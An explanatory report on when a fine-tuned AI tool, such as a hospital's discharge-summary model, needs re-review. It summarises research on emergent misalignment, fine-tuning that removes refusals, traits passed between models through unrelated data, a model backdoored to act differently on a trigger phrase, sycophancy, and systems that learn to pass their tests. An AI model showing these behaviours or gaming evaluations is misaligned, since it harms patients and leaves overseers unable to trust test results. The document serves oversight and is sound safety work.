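The original test was narrow. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the team that ran it chose the eight main questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers to those questions 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

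Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained each model once on secure code and once on insecure code, so that any difference would come from the flaws in the code and not from fine-tuning itself. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, completed the betrayal sentence by saying the speaker would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it said the speaker would track the person down with a gun.

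They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But of 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, only two became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three more did in one. The two that did in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect.

The misalignment also tended to appear late in training, after a model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90 percent of the new skill with no misalignment detected. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but making smaller changes at each training step removed about three quarters of its misalignment.

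The rest of the evidence makes early stopping look less dependable. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, and stopping early, with 90 percent of the skill learned, never prevented this. The comparison is partly unfair, because reckless advice about patients is close to what the test measures. But one early-stopped model also behaved much like its fully trained counterpart when given prompts meant to provoke misalignment, so the misalignment may already have been there but been harder to elicit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also tried to separate the skill from the side effect, by varying the training schedule for one narrow task, and found no strong run that learned the task as well while staying better aligned.

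The link with size has not held up well either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 questions for each. They scored how far each model moved from its original rate of bad answers toward 100 percent, so a model that went from 20 percent to 60 percent would have moved halfway and scored 0.5. Size did not predict the average scores. Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. The two teams used different models, datasets and measures, so neither result settles the matter, and a reviewer shouldn't assume a model is safe because it is small.

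For a reviewer, the more useful finding comes from Domingues and colleagues' comparison of their eight scores with the usual single rate of misaligned answers. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a single rate of zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18. A hospital that receives one overall safety score for a new version can't tell from that score whether the behavior it depends on has changed.

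The causes remain uncertain. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces the effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. A shared location would help explain why different kinds of narrow training have similarly broad effects, although a component may not do the same job in every model. Early evidence also suggests that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. If other researchers confirm this, a reviewer could choose some of the tests before the vendor begins training.

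### When the safety score itself moves

To find out what a modification changed, a reviewer needs a measurement that gives nearly the same result when nothing has changed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined whether safety tests meet this condition in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless datasets, saved 150 versions along the way, and scored each version by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

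Repeated tests of the same version gave different scores because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Given the same request to insult Asian students, one version rebuked the user in one answer and wrote racist abuse in another. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned versions than for the originals.

The researchers also repeated the training itself with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines such things as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73 percent of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82 percent, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests.

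Variation between repeated tests of one model is measurement error, which a reviewer can reduce by averaging the results. Variation between training runs, however, reflects real differences between the models, so the vendor should test the exact weights it ships. If it tests one model, then repeats the training and ships the new one, the hospital has no test results for the model it received.

When scores are unstable, a version that has become worse may happen to score as well as its predecessor, and a harmless update may look dangerous after an unlucky run. Fraser's models had at most seven billion weights, and the variation may be smaller in the much larger models behind many current products. Repeating a retest to measure its false alarm rate would also show how much a particular product's scores vary.

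### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A hospital that reads the new training data instead of testing the model can miss changes in the model's behavior. Reading would not have revealed the change in the experiments on refusals, because the data contained nothing objectionable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes another example, from Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes expressed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

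Cloud's team found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in one small open model. Another team found it in a second small model. A preference for cats is harmless, but Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud's team also passed on misalignment from one model to another.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If so, a vendor might avoid it by training another way. But LoRA also protected refusals in Guo's smallest experiment, so a vendor that stops using it to avoid the effect may make a loss of refusals more likely.

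A vendor may run this risk whenever it trains one model on text that another model wrote. Some of the hospital's old summaries may be drafts that the earlier version of the tool wrote and physicians signed after light editing. A laboratory might likewise have a trusted research model write training data for its successor. If the earlier model has an undiscovered fault, the later one may acquire it, and comparing the two will not reveal it. A reviewer should therefore ask who or what wrote the training data, as well as what the data contain.

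### Updates that change little, or help

The experiments so far are one-sided because researchers studying a danger choose conditions in which they expect to find it. Even so, the same papers contain many cases where little went wrong. Domingues and colleagues trained control versions of their models on good answers to the same questions, and the eight behaviors hardly shifted. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed even when trained on the bad answers, though the researchers suspect that their method reached only part of that model's unusual design.

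Fraser and colleagues found that a model's safety score worsened much less when they fine-tuned it on its own answers than on human answers to the same questions. This suggests that most of the damage comes from unfamiliar content rather than from fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o-mini even became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. The researchers could not inspect that process, but they suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards to it.

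Some updates are meant to repair a model. In Guo's experiments, after training on 100 harmless examples had led a model to give harmful answers, training on ten examples of proper refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. The repaired models did about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge. Those tests don't measure whether a model now refuses too much, which is also a fault in a clinical tool if, for example, it won't discuss the lethal dose of a common drug.

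A repair can also seem faster than it was. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then realigned them. The realignment appeared rapid, but most of that speed disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in answer length. Their experiments were on emergent misalignment, not refusals, so they don't contradict Guo's, but they are a reason to test a repair with questions and answers that look different from those the vendor used to make it.

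A hospital therefore shouldn't presume that an update has done harm, and it has good reason to want updates that correct known faults. But it can't infer from an update's purpose that the update had no other effects. How large a change must be before it requires formal review is partly a legal question.

### Where the comparison with a physician fails

Compared with a returning doctor, a modified model needs checks on a wider range of behavior, but each check can cost much less.

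An internist who returns after four years away may have forgotten doses, but nobody expects her to have become willing to falsify a chart. Medical boards concentrate on her knowledge and skill. They judge her character largely by her past, including any discipline, because character usually changes slowly. But a few hours of training can change a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave rather than what it can do.

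In Guo's results, Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.3 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and 63.6 percent afterward. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 74.3 to 69.7. A reviewer who relied on a test like MMLU, the equivalent of a returning physician's written examination, would have seen a small loss of knowledge and missed the main problem, the rise in harmful answers.

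A modification can also damage skills. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after training on 100 examples, and to 28.0 after 5,000, when guessing would earn about 25. A model's reviewer therefore has to check both skills and dispositions, including dispositions unrelated to the update. A medical board can usually assume that most of a physician's dispositions are sound.

A harmful change matters even more when a system runs as many copies. A doctor's gaps affect her own patients, and her colleagues have different gaps. But suppose 40 hospitals each use the same summary tool for 50 discharges a day, and an update causes it to omit an allergy in one more draft out of every hundred. That adds 20 faulty drafts a day across the hospitals, starting on the first day. In safety research, a laboratory may have several copies of a model check one another's work. If the copies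 all miss the same kind of error, their agreement is very weak evidence that the work is correct, so at least one of the checkers should be a different model or a person.

The same fact makes re-vetting cheaper. A medical board has to assess every returning physician separately, but one thorough test of a set of weights is informative about every copy, so the 40 hospitals could share its cost. Each hospital would still need a smaller test of its own, because instructions, tools and patient records vary between hospitals.

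An AI tool is also much easier to test before use. The internist can't show how she practices without treating patients, which is why Maine starts her under direct supervision. A hospital can run a new version of the tool on last year's charts overnight, without affecting anyone's care. The test can include rare and dangerous cases that a supervised physician might not see in a year.

Such tests reveal only the behavior they provoke. Qi's team deliberately built a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of prohibited requests in an ordinary audit, but to 63.3 percent when the requests included a particular phrase. A physician may also take more care while a supervisor is watching, but a single phrase can't make her abandon the good behavior she showed in testing. A clean result before use therefore reduces the need for monitoring afterwards but doesn't remove it.

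The greatest advantage of re-vetting an AI tool rather than a physician is that the old version still exists. A board can test what the internist knows now, but it can't measure what she has lost because nobody can examine her as she was four years ago. A hospital can give both versions of the tool the same 2,000 charts and compare the drafts. If 1,900 pairs agree on every drug, dose and allergy, physicians need to read only the other 100 to see what the update changed. They will miss errors that both versions make, but the update didn't introduce those.

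A hospital that can keep using the old version also has less reason to rush its review than a clinic short of doctors has to rush a returning physician's assessment. But vendors sometimes withdraw an old version before a customer has finished testing the new one. The hospital's contract should therefore guarantee access to the approved version for at least as long as a review takes.

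## Deciding whether the change needs a new review

A full review after every update costs too much, so a hospital needs a way to identify the important updates before fully examining them. Regulators and AI companies have used five triggers: the time since the last review, the computing power used for the change, a measured change in behavior, a new use, and a departure from a plan approved in advance.

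The rules that use these triggers have different purposes. A change to a medical device may need a regulator's approval before anyone uses it. In California, a change to one of the largest AI models may only require its developer to publish a report. The European Commission's rule on computing power mainly determines which company is responsible for a modified model. An update that triggers none of these rules can still make discharge summaries worse, so the hospital needs its own rule.

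### Time since the last review

Medical boards and hospitals rely heavily on reviews at fixed intervals, which are easy to administer and don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But if a hospital reviewed its AI tools only on this basis, it would re-examine some that hadn't changed, and a tool modified the day after its review would go unchecked until the next one.

AI companies have required new tests at set intervals because an existing model can become more capable as people find better ways to fine-tune it or equip it with tools. In 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, required tests every three months for this reason. It also required them after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, saying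 the shorter one would have made its teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies later dropped the fixed compute multiples.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office an updated safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless neither the model nor its deployment has changed. They must update the report sooner if they have reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training.

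A hospital could also check the summary tool every year, even if the tool hasn't changed, because new drugs arrive and the hospital's record system changes. A yearly check would also catch an update that nobody reported.

### Computing power spent on the change

The clearest numerical rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, as the models behind chatbots can, and the EU's AI Act requires its provider to document it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such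 a change if it used more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the AI Office bases its enforcement on them, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 400 billion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is 10²⁵.

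| Training | Operations | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 times the line |
| The Commission's line | 10²⁵ | – |
| Fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens | 10²² | 1,000 times below |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 summaries of 1,000 tokens each, used three times | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | About 280,000 times below |

The vendor's fine-tuning on the hospital's old summaries is in the last row. But in the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to make some models answer most harmful requests.

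A company that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute can use fixed thresholds instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The thresholds are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A fine-tune that uses 10²² operations falls below both.

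Computing power is also a poor guide to how much more capable a model has become. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving models after their original training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold.

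The main defense of the rule is that developers can work out in advance whether it will apply to them, without running tests or arguing about what counts as significant. It also spares regulators a great deal of paperwork about models that pose little risk, which they would receive if each fine-tune made someone a provider. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The AI Office expects the rule to cover very few of the developers who modify models. The one-third figure is also only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

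That is a reasonable defense of a rule about legal responsibility, but the rule leaves a gap for modifications that don't create a new model. Orrick finds no clear answer in the Act or the guidelines about who is responsible for them. The original provider seems to remain responsible, though the Act doesn't require the company that made the change to tell the provider about it. Orrick recommends that providers require such reports in their contracts. The guidelines also don't specify whether many small modifications count together, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

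### A measured change in behavior

The most relevant trigger is a change in what the system does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered both updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability and new deployment conditions under which an earlier assessment no longer applied. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used alert thresholds, test results meant to warn developers before a model reaches a dangerous capability. These policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

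California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify, so outsiders can at least compare their criteria.

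A rule based on behavior is hard to apply because someone must test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Two proposals combine such a rule with one that is easier to apply. In one, Williams and colleagues suggest mixing specific criteria, such as an amount of computing power, with a general one, such as whether the developer has reason to believe that a change makes the risk unacceptable. The general criterion fits the purpose of the law better and needs fewer updates, but it leaves developers less sure whether the law applies to them.

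In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for new risks a modification might introduce and existing ones it might worsen. They also recommend Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection.

In a common version of that method, a team scores each factor from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst, and multiplies the three scores. Suppose the hospital's team gives an omitted allergy 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 144. An overlong summary might score 2, 6 and 1, which multiply to 12. The team would then check allergies after even a tiny fine-tune. The scores are guesses, though, and multiplying them can give a rare disaster a low result. A fatal error that scores 10, 1 and 1 gets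 only 10, less than the overlong summary, so the team should also consider severity by itself.

The hospital can avoid most of the circularity by running a short screening test on every new version. The test should cover the behaviors that the approval depends on, including those the update was not meant to affect, and a bad result on any of them should lead to a full review. Because software can compare the drafts, the test costs much less than a review and still measures behavior directly, which computing power doesn't.

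### A new use, or a change outside the original assessment

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring and education, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements.

An AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

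CERRE, a think tank, illustrates the definition with an invented retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. Other cases are less clear. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups of people. Or it might use a setting the vendor provides to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. That changes no code or training data, but it may still change the risk.

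CERRE wants regulators to publish criteria and lists of examples for such cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to its project, and companies like these would benefit from predictable rules and few reassessments. Even so, the paper's examples show that the definition needs more guidance, which the AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. The office has some time, because an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

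Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a customer, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. If the summary tool counted as high-risk and the hospital itself gave it the ability to place orders, the hospital could take on duties that had belonged to the vendor.

A new use is usually easier to recognize than a change in behavior, and recognizing it requires no testing. But a use can spread without anyone deciding on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff, and people in the hiring department start using it to summarize CVs and then to compare candidates. It is unclear when this becomes a high-risk use, partly because nobody had assessed the assistant for a particular purpose. If the assistant can also plan and use other software, it may carry out parts of a high-risk task that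 nobody assigned to it.

The hospital can supply the missing reference point by listing the permitted uses in its first approval. If a nursing home starts to rely on the drafts for medication instructions, the hospital can see that it never approved this use, even though the software is the same.

### Changes planned in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. The maker of an approved device generally must submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker lists planned changes in the plan and submits it with the device application. If the FDA approves both, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

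The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts.

The first is a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker plans. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials advised makers to list only a few specific changes they can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy on the same kind of patients, accepting the same kind of data from a new source, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device must keep its intended use.

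The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, test the new version, release the update and inform users. It also sets out which tests the new version must pass. The FDA recommends a table linking each listed change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it, so reviewers can see whether any change lacks a test.

The third part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The maker compares each modified version with the device before any of the changes. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another, their combined effect, and whether they affect the device's other functions.

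The FDA illustrates a plan with a hypothetical device that highlights possible cancers during imaging and is used with an imaging drug. The approved plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unflagged) stay above stated levels. The maker retrains the software according to the protocol and makes image processing 20 percent faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original's. It can release this version without a new application but must document the change. The maker then wants to use the device with a different dose of the drug. It must apply again because the plan doesn't include this change, which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

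If retraining had made the software faster but lowered sensitivity below the stated level, the plan would not have covered the result, even though it listed the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) treats failure to meet the plan's performance criteria as a possible deviation from the plan. A maker who sells a device that deviates from its plan may face seizure of the product or a court order.

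Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4 percent) authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Plans are optional and take work to prepare, so some makers may not prepare one because they don't expect to make changes that need it. The study did not measure whether devices with plans were safer.

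The study did find weaknesses in what hospitals can learn about the plans. Only 72 percent of the plans reported all three parts and a plan for notifying users. Of the plans that explained how users would hear about changes, 30 percent included direct correspondence and 70 percent relied on the labeling or instructions, which a physician who has used the device for a year may never reread.

The AI Act's exception for changes foreseen in the first assessment works in a similar way. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment, because a broad definition means fewer reassessments later. A vendor might list "improvements to the model" and claim that this covers nearly any change. The hospital can prevent this by following the FDA's advice to keep the list short, specific and testable, whether or not its summary tool counts as a medical device.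 Its approval could list yearly fine-tuning for house style, provided the new version omits no more allergies than the baseline version, which is the last version the hospital fully vetted.

Even a careful plan can miss effects on other systems. In another example from CERRE, a hospital's AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses the estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. An update that the plan covers makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients but also changes the range of scores the second system receives. The alarms may then work less well, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A hospital therefore needs to know which other systems use a tool's output and to check them when the tool changes.

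### Updates that nobody announces

Most of these triggers work only if the hospital knows about the change, and a yearly check may find it months late. Many products use a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company can replace it overnight. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it agree with users too readily. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay published by OECD.AI, repeats one example in which a user wrote about having stopped taking medication and the model replied that it was proud of them. A mental health assistant built on GPT-4o could have started behaving this way without its developer changing anything.

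The essay draws on an analysis of 143 changelogs, the notes that developers publish about updates, from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. By the researchers' count, 61.1 percent of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8 percent concentrated on safety and security. The first figure doesn't show that those updates did harm. It includes new features and wider availability, and the essay gives a new iPhone app as one example of such changes. Changelogs also omit any change that a developer chose not to publish, so they can't show how common unannounced updates are.

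The essay recommends a full risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or extend a model to new platforms, and a simpler one or none for minor improvements, so as to encourage safety updates. Grading updates by type is sensible, but a vendor's description of an update as "minor" is weak evidence that it is, because updates can have unintended effects.

The hospital's best protection is a contract that fixes the version and requires notice before any change. The hospital can also send the same test charts to the service every week and look for a shift larger than the usual variation between runs. This check might miss a change that reaches only some users. CERRE notes that developers commonly test new versions on randomly selected users, so the test charts could go to the old version while some physicians receive drafts from the new one. The contract should exclude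 the hospital from such experiments.

### Systems that keep learning

A system that learns in use has no separate updates to announce. The laws described above deal with this by setting limits beforehand. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider determined and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. An FDA plan can also include automatic changes, and FDA officials suggest setting clear boundaries on them. Both approaches depend on someone checking that the system stays within its limits.

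Frequent testing can distort the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system that learns from everything it encounters also learns from its tests, and may become good at passing them without becoming safer. The hospital can avoid this by saving a copy of the system every week, switching off learning in the copy and testing that. It should compare each copy with the baseline version, not only with the previous week's copy, to detect slow drift.

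The essay also suggests logging what the system learns, so that investigators can later trace when its behavior changed. It proposes separating the parts that govern safety from the parts that learn, and inspecting the model's internal workings after each round of learning to check that the mechanisms responsible for refusals are still there. It acknowledges that the tools for this inspection don't yet exist.

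For now, a hospital should allow such learning only if the vendor can pause it, test a saved copy and restore an earlier one. Otherwise, the hospital can't enforce the limits in its approval and should ask for a version with fixed weights.

### A decision procedure

The hospital's own staff should make this decision, since the vendor has an interest in avoiding a review. In a laboratory, neither the AI system under review nor copies of it should make the decision.

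1. **Find out what changed.** If the vendor can't explain the change, keep the approved version in use. If that version is no longer available, suspend the permission until a full review is complete.
2. **Look for changes that always need a full review.** These are a successor model, a new use, a new power to act, and the removal of a safeguard.
3. **Check the plan.** If the approval listed this change, the vendor followed the agreed method and the results met the stated limits, accept the new version and record the decision.
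4. **Screen everything else.** Compare the new version with the baseline version on each behavior that the approval depends on. If any result crosses its limit, start a full review.
5. **Keep a backstop.** Set a date for the next full review, and bring it forward if differences from the baseline version build up or a serious error occurs.
6. **Check the law separately.** The vendor or the hospital may have legal duties even when the screening finds no problem, and having no such duties is no reason to skip it.

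The fine-tune for house style goes to step 4 because the hospital's original approval did not list any permitted changes. If the update also let the tool place orders, it would go to a full review under step 2. A laboratory's plan to replace its trusted research model with a successor would also go to a full review, however well the successor scored on the screening test.

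## Deciding how much of the earlier record counts

When an internist asks to return to practice, a medical board counts her nine earlier years in her favor, but it has no formula for how much. A hospital reviewing a modified AI system can calculate what follows from counting a given amount of the system's earlier record. The calculation doesn't settle how much to count, but it shows which parts of the hospital's reasoning are evidence and which are guesses.

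Suppose the discharge-summary tool wrote 3,000 summaries before the vendor fine-tuned it, without a serious failure such as omitting an allergy or inventing a dose. The fine-tuned version has written 300, also without a serious failure. The hospital wants to know how often the new version might fail.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance of a serious failure on one task, and n the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

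(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound used earlier, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

The old version completed 3,000 tasks without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate. The new version has completed only 300, so its bound is 1 percent. It may be just as safe as the old one, but the hospital hasn't yet seen enough of its work to rule out a much higher failure rate. At 50 discharges a day, the new version would need another 54 days without a failure to bring its bound down to 0.1 percent on new evidence alone.

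### Discounting the old tasks

The power prior, a statistical method introduced by Ibrahim and Chen, gives old evidence partial weight. For each possible failure rate p, it raises the probability of the old record to a power a between 0 and 1. If the old record is n₀ tasks without a failure, its probability changes from (1 − p)^n₀ to (1 − p)^(a × n₀), which is the probability of a × n₀ tasks without a failure. If the new version has completed n₁ tasks without a failure, the reviewer can apply the rule of three to a total of a × n₀ + n₁ tasks.

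| Discount factor a | Tasks that count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the old record) | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 1 (full carry-over) | 3,300 | 0.09% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the bound varies elevenfold with a number that nobody has measured for this tool.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the factor that gives the best predictions on average. For a single failure rate, it is

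a = 1 / (2 × n₀ × D + 1),

where D measures how far the new version's failure rate has moved from the old one's. If nothing has changed, D is zero and the old tasks count in full. Suppose instead that the rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. D is then about 0.0024, and the 3,000 old tasks are worth roughly 195 new ones. A million old tasks would be worth only about 208, because a longer record of a different system doesn't make it any less different. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so these figures are rough when failures are this rare.

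The hospital needs D to choose the discount, but D depends on the failure rate the hospital is trying to find. Reznik points out that a rough estimate of D is enough, since a moderate error in the discount matters little. But 300 clean tasks are consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 1 percent, so they don't give even a rough estimate of D. The formula is also designed to make the best prediction on average, not to protect patients from an underestimate of the failure rate.

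Some statisticians estimate the discount from the data. This doesn't solve the problem either, because the usual version of the method discounts old data even when it agrees with the new data, as Pawel, Aust and Held showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022).

A more practical approach is to work backwards from the bound the hospital will accept. If that is 0.5 percent, the hospital needs 600 tasks in total, so it has to count only a tenth of the old record. If it insists on 0.2 percent, it needs 1,500 tasks and has to count two fifths of the old record. The reviewers can then debate whether it is safe to count one old task in ten after a small fine-tune, which is easier than agreeing on an exact discount. They should ask this separately for each behavior, since the fine-tuning cast doubt on the system's record with allergies but not on its record of obeying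 the limit on altering patient records.

### Two possibilities instead of a discount

A discount of 0.5 treats every old task as half relevant, which is often inaccurate after a software update. If the fine-tuning left the tool's handling of allergies alone, the old tasks are nearly as informative as new ones, but if it disturbed that handling, they are misleading.

A simple model represents this directly. Suppose the reviewers think there is a 90 percent chance that the failure rate is still 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is now 0.5 percent. The old record enters through the first rate and through their confidence that it still applies. After n clean tasks, the odds in favor of the worse case are

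(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.995 / 0.999)ⁿ.

The first fraction is the odds before testing. The second is the ratio of the two versions' chances of completing one task without a serious failure. Both versions nearly always succeed, so each success changes the odds very little.

| Clean tasks by the new version | Chance that the failure rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 60 | 8% |
| 300 | 3% |
| 600 | 1% |

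A trial of 60 summaries, a little over a day's work at this hospital, is therefore almost worthless for this purpose, because a version with the worse rate would complete it without a failure 74 percent of the time. The hospital needs about 600 summaries without a failure, or 12 days of discharges, to bring the chance that the version has the worse rate below 1 percent.

The hospital also needs more clean tasks when the possible deterioration is smaller. About 125 are enough if the worse case is a failure rate of 2 percent, but it needs about 2,400 if the worse case is 0.2 percent. For a successor model, the reviewers might start at even odds between failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and they would then need about 1,150 clean tasks instead of 600.

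The hospital should decide in advance how it will interpret a failure, because even an unchanged version has only a 55 percent chance of completing 600 tasks without a failure. In this model, one failure among the 600 leaves about a 5 percent chance of the worse case. That is a reason to test more, but only weak evidence that the update did harm.

The starting figure of 90 percent is as much a guess as the discount was, but the hospital is more likely to find evidence for it. If the hospital had tracked 50 earlier updates to similar tools and found that five made serious failures more common, 90 percent would be a reasonable starting figure.

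### Replacing software with a version believed to be better

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this problem for years, because systems with good records also get replaced in plants and vehicles. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers cases such as a new protection system for a nuclear reactor. The assessor knows a good deal about the old system and has some confidence, but not certainty, that the new one is no worse.

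Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one is too optimistic if they assume it is merely as good and then update that belief as it passes tests, even though this sounds cautious. Suppose the old system might have been excellent, mediocre or terrible. The improvement could have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. A terrible system would soon have failed its tests, but a mediocre one may well pass them, so passing is less reassuring than it would have been for the old system.

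They avoid this mistake with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the method finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. In one of their examples, an assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands and is 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse. To support a failure rate of about 1.1 in 10,000, the new system must complete 100,000 demands without a failure. A conventional calculation that ignores the old system supports the same rate, with 99 percent confidence, after about 40,400. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the old record helps, and a stricter claim takes 100,000 failure-free demands instead of the conventional 175,000. The comparison is loose because the conventional figures are confidence bounds and the others are worst-case averages, but it shows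 how much testing a cautious assessor can require when 10 percent doubt remains.

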